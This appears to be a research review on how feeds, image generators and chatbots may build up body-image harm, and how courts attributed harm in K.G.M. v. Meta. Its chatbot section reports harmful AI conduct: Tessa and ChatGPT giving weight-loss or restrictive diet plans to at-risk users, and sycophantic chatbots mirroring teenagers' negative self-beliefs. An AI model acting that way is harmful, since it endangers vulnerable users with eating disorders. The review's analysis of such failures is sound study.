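A scripted audit tests only the behavior its designers thought of. *AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) instead uses reinforcement learning to find which actions steer a TikTok feed towards a chosen kind of content. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions and repeats those that earn rewards.

Each video gets two scores from 0 to 1, one for how closely it matches the topic and one for how negative or sad it is. If the target is sad videos about eating disorders, the goal is the point (1, 1). The reward for an action depends on the next video:

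reward = 1 − (distance from the video to the goal) / √2

The √2 is the largest possible distance, so a cheerful cat video at (0, 0) gives a reward of 0. A video that scores 0.8 for topic and 0.4 for sadness gives a reward of about 0.55. After each step, the program updates its estimate of how much reward each action, such as liking or skipping, will eventually bring. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random.

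Le and colleagues ran eight experiments on TikTok using a program that chooses its actions to maximize a score. In one comparison, the program got twice as much negative mental health content as a control. The method could help a regulator find out how few actions it takes to fill a new account's feed with extreme dieting content. But the program looks for the most effective route to that content, and real teenagers don't choose their actions that way. Sadness is also a poor proxy for harm. In the team's own illustration, the route ends at a video of someone describing how hard it is to recover from an eating disorder without support.

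### Final state and cumulative exposure

Audits often compare the start of a feed with the end. For harm that builds up, what comes in between also counts. In these three invented feeds, an account receives 20 videos in each of 30 rounds:

| Feed | Harmful videos per round | Change from first round to last | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in every round | 0 | 30 |
| B | 1 in rounds 1–5, 6 in rounds 6–25, 1 in rounds 26–30 | 0 | 130 |
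| C | None until round 30, then 3 | +3 | 3 |

A and B tie for best when ranked by the change, and C is the worst, but ranking by the total makes C the best and B by far the worst.

A total is the better measure if effects last, but the most recent rounds matter more if effects fade quickly. In the accumulation model, with each round as one day, feed B leaves the viewer about four times as badly affected as feed A on day 30 if 95% of an effect persists to the next day. If only half persists, the difference is about 16%, because the viewer has largely recovered from the heavy period.

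In *User-Side Interventions Reduce Harmful Content Exposure in Algorithmic Feeds*, Li, Chhabra and Wojcieszak used both kinds of measure in a simulation on the real YouTube to test whether software on the user's side could make recommendations safer. Their simulated users were automated browsers that first watched about 100 videos, of which 0%, 25% or 50% were harmful, and then went through 30 rounds of recommendations. In each round, a classifier checked the recommended videos, and the software either left the list alone, moved likely harmful videos to the bottom, or replaced them with harmless ones. The simulated user then picked a video, usually one near the top, and the choice became part of its history. The study had 18 conditions, which combined the three histories, the three treatments and two parts of YouTube (the homepage and the "Up Next" list), with 1,000 simulated users in each.

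On the homepage, moving harmful videos down the list helped by both measures. Among users with no harmful history, the harmful share of recommendations rose by 2.5 percentage points over the 30 rounds without the software and by 0.8 points with it. On "Up Next", the software made no significant difference to the change between the first and last rounds, but the cumulative share was lower with it. For users with a 25% harmful history, that share was 1.06% without the software and 0.80% with it, or 106 compared with 80 harmful videos per 10,000 recommendations.

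An audit that compared only the first and last rounds would have missed this improvement. The software may have helped most in the middle rounds, as in the invented example. Or it may have helped a little throughout, and the difference was too small to detect by comparing two rounds but large enough to detect in an average over 30.

The study's total for "cumulative harmful exposure" counts the videos YouTube offered before the software changed the list. Under the replacement treatment, a real user would have seen none of the videos the classifier flagged. The total therefore measures how the software changed what YouTube offered, rather than what reached the viewer. The study covered physical, sexual and hateful content, not body image, and its classifier read only titles and descriptions. Harmful videos were so rare on "Up Next" that many of the flags there could be false alarms. An audit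 of body image would also have to count permitted videos that focus on appearance, and report both their number and their share.

### Small samples and closed platforms

An audit shows what a system delivers in response to a given pattern of behavior, at one time and place. A single example can disprove a platform's claim that its system never recommends starvation diets to 13-year-olds. Estimating a rate takes many accounts, and detecting a trend requires repeating the same test. The campaign groups' audits are good evidence that a system has delivered particular content, but weak evidence of rates or trends. These groups also choose the starting videos, the labels and the headline, and alarming results help their campaigns, though CCDH did publicize an improvement.

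Yet outsiders have little better evidence, partly because of the platforms themselves. Kaplan and colleagues had to get around the TikTok app's security to record what it showed. Mosnar and colleagues lost accounts to bans, and argue that platforms should exempt legitimate audits. YouTube could check CCDH's figure of one in nine against millions of real recommendations in its own logs. Until it publishes such a check, the figure is a reasonable basis for asking questions but a poor estimate of what girls see.

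Even a perfect audit can't show how many people behave like the test accounts, or how the videos affect viewers. Few teenagers watch every fitness video to the end and skip everything else. Donated records can help with the first problem because they show how people scroll. Participants in the 2024 study of TikTok feeds received about 370 videos a day. If 38% of those were about fitness, as in Kaplan and colleagues' test, a user would pass the fifteen-year-old's three-month total of 1,800 in less than two weeks. Researchers would need experiments and cohort studies to find out whether that many videos would harm the user.

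## Images and advice from generative systems

People come across generated images in their feeds, and they also use generative systems directly, to edit their own pictures, to request images of bodies, and to ask about food, weight and looks. The four routes of exposure leave different records:

| Route | What builds up | Who holds a record |
|---|---|---|
| Generated bodies in feeds | Views of idealized strangers, mixed with real ones | The platform, though its log may not show which items are synthetic |
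| Altered pictures of oneself | Views of a slimmer or smoother version of one's own face and body | The editing app if it uses a server, otherwise only the phone; live filters may leave no record |
| Images a user requests | Requests, revisions and saved pictures | The company that runs the generator, or only the user if it runs on a home computer |
| Chatbot conversations about weight, food or looks | Advice, plus whatever the system retains about the user | The chatbot company, and the user's own chat history |

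No company has data on all four. A donated TikTok file would list the address of a generated video, but not the selfies that the same person slimmed in an editing app. People can't reliably report their exposure to generated bodies either. Teenagers interviewed for *Adolescents' Experiences of Social Media Content Types and Wellbeing* said it was sometimes hard to tell generated images from real ones when scrolling quickly. In Axios' *The body image battle is real in 2026* (2026), Katy Bruchmann, who leads a lab on social comparison at Santa Clara University, predicts that virtual influencers will copy celebrities who have become very thin, but nobody seems to have counted generated bodies in real feeds.

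### What image generators produce by default

The largest audit, *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, 2026), tested 27 image generators released between 2022 and 2026, including those from OpenAI, Google and Midjourney. Most prompts gave an ethnic or national label, a sex and an occupation, and none mentioned looks. The team used three programs that score attractiveness to compare the resulting 51,300 faces with 89,435 photographs of real people. They also had 550 American adults rate 1,374 of the generated and photographed faces from 1 to 7. The photographs averaged 3.10, and the faces from each of the 23 generators with enough rated images averaged 0.34 to 2.06 points higher.

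For generators with several releases, the software and the human raters disagreed about the trend:

| Generator | Lead over photographs, by software (d) | Lead over photographs, by human raters (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Midjourney v6 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Midjourney v7 | 0.77 | 1.57 |
| Midjourney v8 | 0.36 | 1.62 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 1.15 | 2.06 |
| GPT Image 2 | 0.65 | 1.81 |

An auditor who relied on software alone would have concluded that the problem was going away. Alvero and colleagues suggest that software trained on real photographs may fail to measure what people find appealing in newer synthetic faces. They trust the human ratings more, which correlated with the software's scores at only 0.48 to 0.61.

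All three pieces of software gave their lowest scores to faces generated from prompts for Black, Ethiopian and Nigerian people. The main one scored White faces 0.61 standard deviations above Black faces in the generated images but only 0.23 above in the photographs, so bias in the software can't explain the whole gap. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025) audited 5,984 images and found that 86.5% showed people with lighter skin, and raters placed 74% in a younger age group.

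These audits provide little evidence about body size, and the best evidence comes from an older generator, OpenAI's DALL-E 3. In *Decoding Fatphobia*, Warren, Weiss and colleagues (2025) asked it for 100 photos of "a person who is" each of 40 traits, such as lazy, diligent, greedy and charitable. Four people rated every body against a row of drawings from very thin to very fat. By this measure, 24.4% of the generated people were underweight, compared with 1.6% of Americans, and 3.4% were overweight or obese, compared with 73% of Americans. None of the 2,023 people generated for the twenty positive traits was overweight. Thinness was not limited to positive traits, though, since 87% of the people generated for "poor" were underweight.

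The raters came from the research group and judged weight by eye, so the percentages are approximate. But the gap between 3.4% and 73% is far too large for rater error or bias to explain.

A University of Toronto team coded 300 images from Midjourney, DALL-E and Stable Diffusion. Images of athletes were far more likely than the others to show very low body fat and defined muscles, according to the University of Toronto's *New KPE study investigates the ideal body, according to AI* (2025). The team's own article, republished in MedBound Times as *AI is Perpetuating Unrealistic Body Ideals, Objectification and a lack of Diversity*, reports that 98.4% of the athletes were lean and 93.4% were muscular. Of the 300 images, 120 came from prompts that requested only a full-body photo of "a female" or "a male". None of these 120 showed a woman over 40, a bald man or a visible disability, according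 to University Affairs' *AI bots push beauty stereotypes*.

### How an average can be a fault

A picture of a slim young woman is a reasonable response to a request for a picture of a woman, and a moderator would have no grounds to object to it, but generators produce such pictures too often. If a generator drew adults in the same proportions as the US population, the chance of getting five in a row who were neither overweight nor obese would be 0.27⁵, or about 0.1%. At the rates Warren and colleagues found, it would be 0.966⁵, or about 84%. Someone who asks for a few pictures of ordinary people will therefore usually see no one who is overweight or obese.

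Whether this skew is a fault depends on the benchmark. American body weights would be a poor benchmark for a user in Japan, and someone designing a fashion advertisement may want people who look like fashion models. Magazines and stock photographs are skewed too. But DALL-E 3's images of a "healthy" person are hard to defend on any benchmark, because 46% of the people in them were underweight.

Part of the cause may be the way developers improve their generators. They ask people which of several images is better, train a preference model to predict the answers, and adjust the generator to score well on that model. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026), 47 people ranked sets of four faces that were all presented as AI-generated, though half were real photographs. Between two real faces, people tended to rank the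 one they found more attractive as the better image, even when the instructions asked only about image quality.

The team then used software to change one feature at a time in 100 faces, and scored the results with five preference models. In four of the models, attractiveness correlated with the score more strongly than any of the other 39 features did. Three also gave lower scores to chubbier faces (r between −0.45 and −0.58). Generators tuned to such scores could produce attractive faces even when the prompt asked for unattractive ones. A generator can thus learn a body ideal from thousands of small choices about picture quality, without anyone intending it.

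### Seeing generated bodies and edited selves

Alvero and colleagues also tested whether generated faces change how people judge real ones. They asked 570 American adults to assess job applicants. Some participants saw only ordinary photographs, while for others, some of the applications had generated faces that earlier raters had found very attractive. Everyone also assessed the same twelve real candidates. Participants who had seen the generated faces put these candidates forward for interview 72.5% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the other group.

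Generated faces can therefore raise the standard by which people judge others, at least for a few minutes. Participants weren't asked about their own looks, and the experiment used unusually attractive faces. Lightly retouched photographs had no such effect, but the retouching was so mild that heavier editing might still have one.

Labelling generated images may not prevent them from lowering body satisfaction. In one experiment, 296 women who regularly used social media saw ten Instagram pictures of female content creators, and a randomly chosen group learned that AI had played a part in the pictures. Body satisfaction fell in both groups after they saw the pictures, and the information made no significant difference on either of two measures (p = 0.117 and 0.693). If comparison is partly automatic, people may compare themselves with a body even when they know it isn't real.

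But neither group saw neutral pictures, so the whole drop could have come from answering the same questions twice. In that case, the pictures may have done no harm for the labels to reduce. The labels might also have a smaller benefit, and labels with different wording might have a larger one.

An edited picture of oneself might affect people more than a picture of a stranger, because it shows an ideal that looks almost within reach. Soman, Mishra and Chakladar (2026), in *When the AI Self Becomes the Ideal Self*, reviewed eight studies, selected from 624 search results, of filters, avatars and other computer-altered images of the self. They conclude that such images can cause anxiety about looks through the gap between the actual and the ideal self, comparison, and the habit of viewing oneself as an observer would. Avatars that didn't idealize the user seemed less risky, but the studies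 did not measure this consistently. None of the studies measured body appreciation, so they could have missed any benefit to it.

*Impact of artificial intelligence-generated self-images on children's body image development* found that Mexican children with more exposure to generative AI were less satisfied with their bodies. The researchers surveyed the children only once, so the link could arise because children who dislike their looks edit their pictures most.

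### Tests of chatbots

Concern about chatbots and eating disorders dates largely from 2023, when the US National Eating Disorders Association withdrew its support chatbot, Tessa, after it gave users weight-loss advice. Tessa had originally sent only prewritten replies. *From Symptoms to Systems* (Winecoff and Klyman, 2025) reports that the company that supplied the technology had switched it to a generative model without the association's knowledge. The same year that Tessa was withdrawn, *AI and Eating Disorders* (Center for Countering Digital Hate, 2023) reported that six chatbots and image generators had produced harmful content in response to 41% of 180 prompts.

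For *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as three 13-year-olds using ChatGPT. One teenager asked about eating disorders, one about self-harm and suicide, and one about drugs and alcohol. According to Vilcarino's *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis* (2025), the researchers set 20 prompts for each teenager in advance. The group collected 1,200 replies, which would be 20 for each prompt, and classified more than half as dangerous. The Associated Press reviewed over three hours of the conversations. According to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025), ChatGPT usually gave a warning but then provided detailed, personalized plans, including restrictive diets.

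These tests show that the safeguards could fail for a user who asked for something harmful. The headline figure covers all three topics, so it isn't a failure rate for eating disorders. The campaigners chose both the prompts and the labels, and the chatbots have changed since the tests.

Winecoff, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, and Klyman, of Stanford, approached the problem differently. They interviewed 15 clinicians, researchers and advocates about what could go wrong, and grouped the answers into seven risks:

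- generalized advice on diet and health
- encouragement of disordered behavior
- help with hiding symptoms
- images or text that make thinness aspirational
- reinforcement of negative beliefs about oneself
- excessive focus on the body
- narrow views of who gets eating disorders

Winecoff and Klyman's study didn't measure how often chatbots do any of these things. Its main contribution is to explain why correct advice can be unsafe. One psychologist pointed out that a donut is a poor breakfast for someone with diabetes but may be the healthiest choice for someone with anorexia. A chatbot with no information about the user has no basis for choosing between these answers. Winecoff and Klyman also note that an early industry safety benchmark had a category for eating disorders but excluded dieting advice and negative body image from it.

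Two academic evaluations in 2026 tested chatbots on questions like these. *Food Noise & False Safety* (Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models from 2024 with 11,712 prompts. Each prompt combined neutral or risky information about the user with a neutral or risky request. A clinician on the team reviewed 268 of the replies and judged unsafe up to about 30% of those to neutral requests and 68.2% of those in risky contexts. None of the models consistently refused when any advice would have been unsafe.

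Pucci and colleagues also searched the replies for "food noise", language that may encourage intrusive thoughts about food, and found it in nearly every reply that complied with a request. However, their word lists included common healthy foods and cooking methods, so almost any dinner suggestion would match. The clinician's judgments are better evidence, though they come from one person.

In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested three newer models, GLM-5.2, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, on 97 questions from an online eating disorder forum. Each model answered every question once with no biography of the user and 16 more times, each with a different short biography. Another model, Claude, graded each reply on the seven risks, giving two points for low risk, one for medium and none for high. The safety score is the total divided by the maximum of 14. A reply with one high-risk rating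 and six low ones would score 12/14, or 86%, so a score of 80% doesn't mean that 80% of replies were safe.

With biographies, GLM scored 82.8%, Gemma 79.5% and Qwen 67.7%. Without them, scores were six to eight points lower and high-risk ratings were about twice as common, even though the forum's slang and the users' fears often hinted at an eating disorder. Biographies that disclosed an eating disorder raised scores by 10 to 14 points. The models refused outright in only 0.04% of replies (about two in 4,947).

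Body size made the largest difference. Replies to the same question scored about 15 points lower in GLM and Gemma, and 25 points lower in Qwen, when the biography gave a high body mass index instead of a low one. Some extra caution with very thin users makes sense, because low weight is itself dangerous. But people in larger bodies can also starve themselves. An advocate told Winecoff and Klyman that she had gone undiagnosed for 19 years because of the assumption that larger people don't.

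A clinician who checked a sample of Claude's grades agreed with 74% of them. Claude rated the risk lower than the clinician in 18% of cases and higher in 7%, so the replies may have been less safe than Claude rated them. The check covered only replies to questions without biographies, so the comparisons between users are less certain.

### Drift and memory

Wang and colleagues tested only the first reply to a question. Longer exchanges can reach a harmful result through steps that each seem acceptable. For example, someone might ask an image editor ten times to make their waist 3% narrower, each time starting from the latest version. Each change is barely visible, but the final waist is about 26% narrower than the real one (0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74). A test that compared each picture only with the previous one would pass all ten edits.

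Conversations with a chatbot can escalate in the same way. The fifteen-year-old might ask what to eat before football, then how to get leaner, then for a stricter plan because the first one is working. Each answer depends on the conversation so far, so each plan becomes the starting point for the next. Chatbots also tend to agree with users, which researchers call sycophancy. An expert told Winecoff and Klyman that a chatbot could mirror a young person's bad feelings about themselves when it ought to stop.

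Some systems now save facts about a user or draw on earlier conversations, which can extend this process over weeks. If a chatbot has stored a teenager's goal of getting leaner, it may answer a question about dinner a month later with weight-loss advice the teenager didn't ask for. Memory could also protect people. In Wang and colleagues' tests, disclosing an eating disorder made the replies safer, and a system that didn't save the disclosure would lose that benefit in the next session. However, the tests included each user's biography in the same message as the question, so they didn't test memory itself. Companies that want to detect gradual changes would also have to keep more data about users' health, which Winecoff and Klyman note as a privacy risk.

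Most of this is expert judgment and reasoning from how the systems work. Wang and colleagues tried longer conversations with simulated users in a pilot, but the simulated users steered away from the original question, which made the results hard to interpret. They also describe mPACT-ED, a test in which clinicians wrote conversations with several turns and people judged whether models noticed the risk. This is closer to real use, but the user's lines are written in advance, so the user can't become more extreme in response to the chatbot.

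### Evidence of benefit

The privacy that lets someone hide an eating disorder from their family may also let them ask about symptoms they are ashamed of. Winecoff and Klyman argue that the risks don't justify excluding generative systems from this field. They suggest that the systems might widen access to reliable information, help clinicians tailor treatment and help patients follow a recovery plan. Wang and colleagues point out that refusing every question about food would also fail people with ordinary questions.

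Winecoff and Klyman cite research in which chatbots with scripted replies used techniques from cognitive behavioral therapy effectively. Those results may not apply to generative chatbots, which can produce replies that no clinician has approved, as Tessa did.

There is little direct evidence on generative chatbots. In *Exploring Body Image Awareness With a Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agent*, 15 young adults used a chatbot designed to help them reflect on body image. Their average satisfaction rose from 64.8 to 66.5 out of 90. Ten scores went up, four went down and one stayed the same. A standard paired test on these scores gives a p-value of about 0.09, and the study had no comparison group, so chance or repeated questioning could explain the rise. Most participants began with no serious concerns about their bodies.

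Winecoff and Klyman describe a ten-day field study of a chatbot that a research team built to help people manage eating disorders. Participants valued having a place to talk without judgment, but the chatbot sometimes directed their attention to weight or supported dieting. They trusted it enough that they might not have questioned such replies.

None of the safety tests measured what users would have read instead. A flawed chatbot answer may still be better than one from a pro-anorexia forum, or worse than one from a recovery group. *Generative AI for eating disorders* (Yim, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording of AI replies with that of online peer support, but not their effects on readers.

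### Weeks and months of use

No published study appears to have followed people's body image over weeks of ordinary use of image generators or chatbots. The ten-day field study comes closest, but it examined a specialized chatbot and what participants thought of it. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes the literature on eating disorders as relatively small. One study it cites, of 600 Pakistani students, found that those who saw more AI-generated content were less satisfied with their bodies. This finding, like the Mexican survey's, is a correlation.

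Claims about cumulative harm from generative systems rely on research into social media. That research applies best to generated images of bodies in feeds, because viewers see them alongside photographs and often can't tell the two apart. But no trial has shown that the effects of photographs add up over weeks, so cumulative harm is uncertain even for these images.

The inference is weaker for edited selfies and requested images. The user may be the person in the picture, and decides what to change and when to stop. That control could limit exposure, or it could let someone already unhappy produce the pictures that hurt most. It also makes cause and effect harder to separate than in a feed, because each request reflects what the user already wanted.

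Social media research is least informative about chatbot advice, which can affect what people do without changing how they feel about their looks. The five-day magazine experiment suggested that satisfaction can rise while dieting increases, so a study of long-term chatbot use would have to measure eating behavior too.

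## Attributing harm to a system, and to one person's case

If the fifteen-year-old's parents blame TikTok for the skipped breakfasts, they are making three claims. The first is that videos like these harm teenagers on average. The second is that the recommender is responsible, rather than the teenager's own interests or a culture that admires lean bodies. The third is that this teenager would have been better off without the recommender. Experiments and cohort studies mostly address the first claim, and they show brief drops in body satisfaction more clearly than any cumulative effect over months.

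### The same person under another ranking rule

To find out what a recommender contributes, researchers would have to compare a person's body image under the platform's ranking rule with what it would have been under a different rule. If R is the actual rule and R′ the alternative, the system's effect on that person's body satisfaction is

Y(R) − Y(R′)

Each ranking rule produces its own exposure history. Researchers have to name the alternative rule, R′, because every feed needs some order. R′ could put the newest posts first, rank posts by popularity, or keep the current system but limit repetition. For someone who mostly watches chess, a popularity ranking might bring more fitness influencers than the personalized feed does. The same recommender can therefore look harmful compared with one alternative and protective compared with another.

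It is tempting to ask what percentage of the exposure comes from the system and what percentage from the user, but that question often has no single answer. These invented figures show how many appearance-focused videos a teenager sees each day:

| | Newest first | Ranked by predicted watch time |
|---|---|---|
| Little interest in fitness | 2 | 3 |
| Strong interest in fitness | 8 | 20 |

The teenager in the bottom right cell sees 18 more videos a day than the one in the top left. Interest alone adds 6 and ranking alone adds 1. The other 11 appear only when both are present, so any division of them between teenager and platform is a convention. The effect of a different rule is clearer. The interested teenager would see 12 fewer videos a day.

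Both columns hold the wider culture constant, because both rules draw on the same pool of videos. Culture influences which bodies creators show and which ones viewers admire. But ranking also influences the pool, because creators copy whatever gets views. An experiment that changes the ranking for a few thousand scattered users doesn't change the pool, so it can't measure this effect. A platform could measure more of it by changing the ranking for entire regions and comparing them.

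### Experiments that change the ranking

Platforms routinely assign users at random to different versions of a ranking system to see which keeps them watching. To estimate the system's effect on body image, a platform could show one group fewer repeated appearance-focused videos than another and survey both groups for several months. Users wouldn't know which version they had, which would remove most of the expectation effects that Meta blamed for the results of Project Mercury.

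The trial would have to be large, because a new ranking rule removes only part of the exposure. Suppose it removed 40% of the videos and the harm fell in proportion. In the accumulation model with r = 0.5, the long-run benefit would be 0.048 standard deviations instead of 0.12, and the trial would need about 6,800 people per group instead of 1,090. Few universities could recruit that many, but a large platform easily could.

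Another option is to give users a chronological feed. Guess and colleagues did this for a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 US election campaign, but measured political attitudes rather than body image. Even if they had found an improvement in body image, it would have been hard to attribute to the order of the posts, because these users also spent much less time on the platforms. A chronological feed also doesn't remove all of a recommender's influence, because earlier recommendations may have led people to the accounts they follow.

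Simulated users can help separate the effects of a user's choices from those of the system's recommendations. Researchers give two automated accounts the viewing history of the same real person. One account then ignores the recommendations and watches what the person went on to watch, while the other watches only what the system recommends. If the account that follows recommendations sees fewer diet videos, the person's own searches and subscriptions probably explain some of the difference. Researchers can use such accounts to measure differences in exposure, but not harm to body image.

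No published experiment appears to have randomly changed a platform's ranking and measured body image. A test of a different feature shows why such an experiment would be worth doing. *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) reports that teenagers in focus groups told Facebook (now Meta) that counts of "likes" made them anxious. The company hid the counts in a pilot called Project Daisy. Teenagers may have been right that the counts bothered them, but hiding the counts didn't change the company's overall measures of well-being.

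### What teenagers said about Instagram

The best-known figures on Instagram and body image have the same problem, since they come from people's own explanations. Between 2019 and 2021, Facebook's researchers studied teenagers' mental health through focus groups, online surveys and diary studies. In a March 2020 presentation, they reported that 32% of teenage girls blamed Instagram for adding to their unhappiness at times when they already disliked their bodies. They had put it more bluntly on a 2019 slide: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

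The slide summarized answers only from girls who already had body image issues. If, hypothetically, 40% of girls had such issues, a third of them would be about 13% of all girls. In another study, of teenagers in the US and UK, more than 40% of the Instagram users who felt "unattractive" said the feeling began on the app.

The company objected that the figures didn't show Instagram was toxic for teenage girls. In a public reply later in September 2021, it pointed out that most girls with body image issues said Instagram made those issues better or made no difference. It added that for 11 of the 12 problems on the slide, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who struggled with the problem said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Two of its researchers told Wells and colleagues that it was unclear whether some of the findings were causal and that some studies had small samples.

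The company was right about who the figures described and that they didn't establish cause. But its comparison with the other problems partly weakens its argument. If girls simply blamed Instagram for whatever was wrong in their lives, body image should not have been the exception.

To answer accurately, a girl would have to know how she would have felt without Instagram. She can notice that she feels worse after ten minutes of scrolling, but she is less able to notice her standard for her own appearance shifting over two years, or to tell whether it would have shifted anyway. So people could blame the app too little or too much. Clinicians face a similar difficulty. Angela Guarda, who directs the eating disorders program at Johns Hopkins Hospital, estimated that social media played a role in about half her patients' disorders, but she could not observe the same patients without it.

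A blinded ranking experiment could test people's own explanations for their poor body image. If those who blame Instagram improve most when it shows them fewer idealized bodies without telling them, their explanations are evidence about the cause.

### From a risk ratio to one person

Suppose researchers had established an average effect. They could then calculate the excess fraction, the share of cases among exposed people that would not have occurred without the exposure, after subtracting any cases the exposure prevented. If RR is the risk ratio, the excess fraction is

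(RR − 1)/RR

In the American study of phone ownership at 12, the adjusted risk ratio for any eating disorder symptom at 14 was 1.49. This gives 0.49/1.49, or about 33%. The confidence interval for the ratio, 1.19 to 1.87, gives a range of 16% to 47%.

Of every 1,000 phone owners in the study, 242 had a symptom. If the ratio is entirely causal, about 162 would have had one without an early phone, which leaves an excess of 80. That excess is about 33% of the 242, but for several reasons it doesn't follow that an owner with symptoms has a 33% chance of having them because of the phone.

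The excess of 80 is the number of cases phones caused minus the number they prevented. If early phones prevented symptoms in 40 children, perhaps by keeping lonely ones in touch with friends, they must have caused symptoms in 120 others, and the share of cases due to phones would be 120/242, or about 50%. The data would look the same as if phones had caused 80 cases and prevented none. The calculation also leaves out children who would have had symptoms by 14 anyway but had them sooner or more severely because of their phones.

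Even without these complications, 33% is an average over different people. If the risk ratio were 3 for children who were already dissatisfied with their bodies and 1.1 for everyone else, the excess fractions would be 67% and 9%, respectively. The figure that applies to a particular child depends on the traits used to group the children, and nobody knows all the relevant traits.

A risk ratio alone can't establish whether an exposure probably caused one person's harm. A lawyer might use a ratio of 2 as the threshold, because civil claims usually have to be more likely true than not and the excess fraction passes 50% when the ratio passes 2. But the exposure may have probably caused a given case even when the ratio is below 2, since the true share of cases it caused can be higher than the excess fraction. A ratio above 2 may reflect confounding, or may not apply to the person in court.

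A population effect can therefore be real even when no one can tell which individual cases it caused. In the simplest version of the example, 80 of the 242 children have symptoms because of a phone and 162 don't, but all of them may skip the same meals and give similar accounts. A person's history can help distinguish them. A teenager whose symptoms began soon after the feed filled with diet videos, eased during a month without a phone and returned with it would have a stronger case than most. A lack of improvement wouldn't rule out harm from the platform, because a personal standard for appearance could persist through a month away.

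### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury decided an individual case. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old Californian known as K.G.M., had sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap, but TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. She said she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9 (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*), though Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) gives 11 for Instagram. She testified that she developed depression and body dysmorphia as she constantly compared herself with others and used beauty filters.

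Body dysmorphic disorder is a psychiatric condition in which a person is preoccupied with flaws in their looks that other people barely notice. It is distinct from an eating disorder and much more serious than ordinary body dissatisfaction, so research on dissatisfaction is at best indirect evidence about the disorder.

Victoria Burke, a therapist, diagnosed K.G.M. with the disorder and with social phobia in 2019, when K.G.M. was 13. According to Interaksyon's *Social media addiction trial takes new turn with therapist's testimony* (2026), Burke drew no conclusion about whether social media had directly caused these problems, but under cross-examination she called it a "contributing factor". Her diagnosis is better evidence of K.G.M.'s condition than of its cause, because it predated the lawsuit and she never assessed how much time K.G.M. spent on social media each day.

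Kara Bagot, a psychiatrist who testified for K.G.M., said that social media use alone had caused K.G.M.'s addiction, which then interacted with family conflict and other stresses to worsen her mental health, "like a snowball rolling down a hill". Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Social Media Is Changing Children's Brains, Expert Testifies in Trial*, reports that Meta's lawyer said Bagot was the only doctor who found an addiction after reviewing K.G.M.'s records. Bagot replied that the records described the criteria for addiction without using the word.

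Sonia Krishna, a psychiatrist who testified for the defense, said K.G.M. had no such addiction and would have had the same mental health outcomes without social media. *Genetics, Family History Behind Plaintiff's Mental Health Struggles, Not Social Media* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Krishna blamed K.G.M.'s struggles on genetics, a volatile family, learning disorders and bullying. Krishna relied on a three-hour interview and more than 200 medical records. K.G.M.'s lawyer questioned her lack of research experience in addiction and accused her of asking leading questions.

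Neither expert could observe K.G.M.'s life without the platforms. The records could show that her anxiety began before she used social media, as Krishna argued, but not how severe it would have become without social media. If family stress and social media made each other worse, as in Bagot's snowball, there may be no correct way to divide the harm between them, as with the 11 extra videos that the teenager's interest and feed jointly produce.

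### What the jury was asked

The legal question was whether each company's negligence was a "substantial factor" in causing harm. Under California's standard definition, in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), conduct qualifies if a reasonable person would think it played a part in the harm. A remote or trivial part isn't enough, but there can be other causes too. An optional sentence excludes conduct if the same harm would have occurred without it, a question Krishna's testimony directly addressed.

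On the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta, the jury answered yes to seven questions:

1. Was Meta negligent in the design or operation of Instagram?
2. Was that negligence a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.?
3. Did Meta know, or should it have known, that Instagram was or was likely to be dangerous when a minor used it in a foreseeable way?
4. Did it know, or should it have known, that users would not realize the danger?
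5. Did it fail to warn of the danger adequately?
6. Would a reasonable platform have warned users or given instructions on safe use?
7. Was the failure to warn or instruct a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.?

The jury gave the same answers to the same questions about YouTube. Nine of the twelve jurors had to agree on each claim, and two consistently disagreed with the other ten.

None of the questions put to the jurors mentioned body dysmorphia, addiction or any other condition. The jurors didn't have to decide whether Instagram had given K.G.M. body dysmorphic disorder, or whether social media harms teenagers in general. A juror who thought the platforms had worsened only her depression could have answered yes to every question.

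The jury did not decide whether appearance-focused content had harmed K.G.M. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for what users post. *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling* (Calvert, 2026) quotes an instruction that the companies could not be liable for showing or "recommending any third-party content". K.G.M.'s lawyers instead attacked features such as infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and beauty filters. Calvert overstates the verdict by writing that the jury found the content was not what harmed her, since jurors were not asked about that. They could have believed that both the features and the posts contributed.

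Features and content are also hard to separate in practice. If infinite scroll keeps someone watching for three hours instead of one, they see more of whatever the feed contains. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Ruling on Submitted Matter* (2025) let the case go to trial. In it, Judge Carolyn Kuhl held that a company could be liable for such a feature even if the feature led the user to harmful content. She agreed with Google that the causation issues were "undeniably complex" and left them to the jury. Beauty filters are the feature most directly connected to body image, because they alter the user's own face.

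### The 70/30 split and the appeals

The jury set compensatory damages at $3 million, without dividing the sum between conditions, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. The *Verdict Form* for damages listed only those two companies, with no line for K.G.M.'s family, her schoolmates, TikTok, Snap or the wider culture. The two shares had to total 100% even if the platforms had contributed only a small part of her distress, so the 70% figure doesn't mean that Instagram caused 70% of her problems.

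Jurors also found that both companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, and added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, bringing total damages to $6 million.

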